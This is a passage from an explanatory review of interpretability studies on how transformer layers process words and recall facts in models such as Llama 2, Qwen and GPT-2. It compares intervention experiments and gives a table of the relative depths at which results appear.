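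Whether early attention or feed-forward steps matter more also differs between models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the noise experiment and found that early feed-forward steps mattered most in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention steps mattered more. In a second test on the Qwen-based models, however, corrupting those attention steps hardly reduced the recovery. Choe and colleagues attribute this to a weakness of the second test, and setting the attention outputs to zero over five layers supported their first result. Each experiment used only 100 prompts per model.

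### When earlier words stop mattering

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, intervened on Llama 2 7B itself while asking it for the capitals of 194 countries. In one experiment, they froze the vectors at all positions before the current one at a given layer, so that later layers could still attend to them but received no updated version. Freezing at about layer 15 of 32 or later made no difference to accuracy, so the feed-forward steps at a country name such as "Italy" had by then done everything this task needed.

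Another experiment replaced the vectors with random ones of the same length. This did little harm only when done after 20 to 25 layers, so the model continued to read from earlier positions for some time after their processing was complete. Random vectors also destroy the attention sink, so the replacement may have done more harm than the loss of information alone would have.

Swapping the country shows more directly when the model reads it. When the researchers replaced the vector at "Italy" with the one for "France" before the last third of the network, the model answered "Paris". When they made the same swap in the last third, the model still answered "Rome".

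This division depends on the task. Llama 2 also tolerated both changes in late layers when it answered questions about a paragraph, but Mistral 7B did not. In simple arithmetic, a related model reached its normal accuracy only when the random vectors were confined to the last 10% of layers, and skipping attention reduced its accuracy to chance at every depth tested.

Late layers can produce large outputs that are still small relative to the residual stream, which usually grows from layer to layer. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) reports that feed-forward outputs grow with depth and are largest in the final layers of 11 models. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, compared each layer's output with the residual stream and found much smaller relative contributions after the midpoint of the network than before it. Neither measure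 shows what a layer adds, so a large late output may only adjust the choice of the next token.

### The depths compared

In *LayerCake*'s curves for Llama 2, punctuation receives the most attention in the first 16% of layers. Content words gain attention until 53% of the way through the model, lose it until 88%, and gain it again at the end. The table puts the other results on the same scale by dividing the layer number by the number of layers. Differences of a few percentage points mean little because studies count layers differently.

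| Result | Model | Depth | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word pieces begin to join | Llama 2 7B | 3–6% | Busigin and Pinter |
| Model can repeat a word from its last piece | Llama 2 7B | 16–22% | Kaplan and colleagues |
| Word senses are easiest to distinguish | Llama 2 | 19–25% | Liu and colleagues |
| Vectors perform worse on most meaning-related tasks | Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 | 40–60% | Rizwan and colleagues |
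| Further processing of the question stops mattering | Llama 2 7B | from 47% | Ben-Artzy and Schwartz |
| Swapping the country stops mattering | Llama 2 7B | from 67% | Ben-Artzy and Schwartz |
| One-token factual answers first rank top | Pythia 6.9B, Llama 3 8B | 47%, 63% | Gupta and colleagues |
| Most heads that link subjects to answers | GPT-2 XL | 50–94% | Geva and colleagues |
| Function words become informative about topic | bigbird-roberta-large | 79% | Vallisa and colleagues |

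The results agree most closely between about 16% and 53% of the way through the layers. In Llama 2, attention to content words rises in this range, and interventions show that the vectors at these words still affect the model's answers. But word senses are already easiest to distinguish near the start of the range, so much of the attention may retrieve meanings that earlier layers computed.

The first 16% of layers fit the attention curves less well. Llama 2 already joins word pieces in these layers, although the name "structural encoding" suggests that word meaning comes later. The curves cannot show this joining.

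Between 53% and 67% of the way through the layers, attention to content words is already declining, but swapping the country still changes the answer. A falling share of attention therefore does not mean that the model has finished using those words. In the last four layers, content words gain attention again, although swapping the country no longer changes Llama 2's answer. Either the heads retrieve something other than the country's identity, or they retrieve it too late to change the answer. Setting the value vectors of content words to zero in only those four layers would show whether the late attention affects the output at all.
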